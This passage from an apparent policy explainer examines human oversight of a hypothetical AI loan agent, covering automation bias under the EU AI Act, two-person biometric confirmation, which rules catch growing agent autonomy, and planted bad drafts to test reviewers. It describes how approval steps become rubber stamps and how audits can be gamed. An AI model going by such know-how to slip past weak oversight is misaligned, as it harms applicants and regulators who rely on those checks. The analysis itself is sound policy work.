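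The Act comes closer than the other two rules to the lender's problem, because it deals with what the overseer knows. But awareness doesn't guarantee attention, and the employee could pass a course on automation bias and still approve every draft in five seconds. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address the causes of over-reliance in a system's design and context, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. An inspector might find it easier to enforce the lender's duty to support its overseers. For example, if the lender expects one person to approve 600 drafts a day, that person can't be overseeing them properly.

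Article 14's rule on biometric identification is much easier to check. Under the text reproduced by the data protection firm DATUREX, nobody may act on certain biometric identifications, such as a match from a face recognition system, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed them. Lawmakers can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

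An inspector can count two confirmations, but their value depends on how well each person checks. If each person independently catches 70 percent of false matches, 9 percent get past both. If each catches only 10 percent, 81 percent get past both. The records would show two confirmations in either case. Two people may also do worse than this calculation suggests, because each may assume that the other is checking carefully.

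### Which changes would the rules catch?

The lender's system could become more autonomous in several ways.

| Change | Ban on the top level | Level 4 certificate | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent writes and runs its own code | Caught | Caught | Caught if oversight no longer suits the system |
| The agent can pay out loans itself | Missed | Caught | Caught if oversight no longer suits the system |
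| The lender removes the approval step | Missed | Caught | Caught if the remaining oversight is too weak |
| The employee approves without reading | Missed | Missed | Caught only if the lender failed to train or support the employee |

The certificate works best for the first three changes because each requires altering the software or its permissions, which an auditor can find. The last change leaves no trace in the software. The Act could apply to any of the four, but only after somebody has judged whether the oversight was good enough, and a lender and a regulator could easily disagree about that.

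### Is an approval rule like a speed limit?

A speed limit of 70 miles an hour is arbitrary, but it works better than an instruction to drive safely, because the driver and the police can both read the number before anyone gets hurt. Similarly, the rule "a person must approve each loan" gives a lender a clear duty and a regulator something to check.

A clear line is also harder to erode gradually. Each removal of a review step can look reasonable by itself, especially if competitors have already dropped the same step. A fixed rule saves people from having to win the argument every time. Aguirre relies on this for the firmest part of the proposal, a cap of 10²⁷ operations on the computation used to train a system. The cap is set in computation rather than levels of autonomy because regulators can count computation, even though it is a very imperfect guide to what an AI can do.

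But the comparison with speed limits fails because the benefit of an approval rule depends on the reviewer's attention. A slower car does less damage in a crash even if the driver is asleep, whereas an approval step does almost nothing if the reviewer isn't reading. The regulator would still see full compliance, and applicants would believe that a person had considered their case. That could be worse than having no rule if it leads the lender to skip other protections, such as an independent check of rejected applications.

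A better equivalent of a speed limit is a restriction that works no matter who is watching, such as a cap on the size of each loan or a ban on running new code. Mitchell and colleagues' rule works this way, though its boundary is unclear. Such restrictions reduce the damage an agent can do, but they don't keep a person in charge of what it does within those limits. For example, a lender may be fairly safe with an agent that can lend at most $2,000 per applicant, even if no one directs the agent's decisions.

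A rule could instead set a numerical standard for what the person actually does. The lender might have to plant 100 bad drafts a year and show that its employee rejects at least half. At 60 drafts a day, the planted drafts would be less than 1 percent of the employee's work. If the employee rejected exactly 50, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rejection rate would run from about 40 to 60 percent, which is narrow enough to identify someone who has stopped reading. But the lender would have a reason to train its staff to recognise the planted drafts, so the regulator would have to write them and keep changing them.
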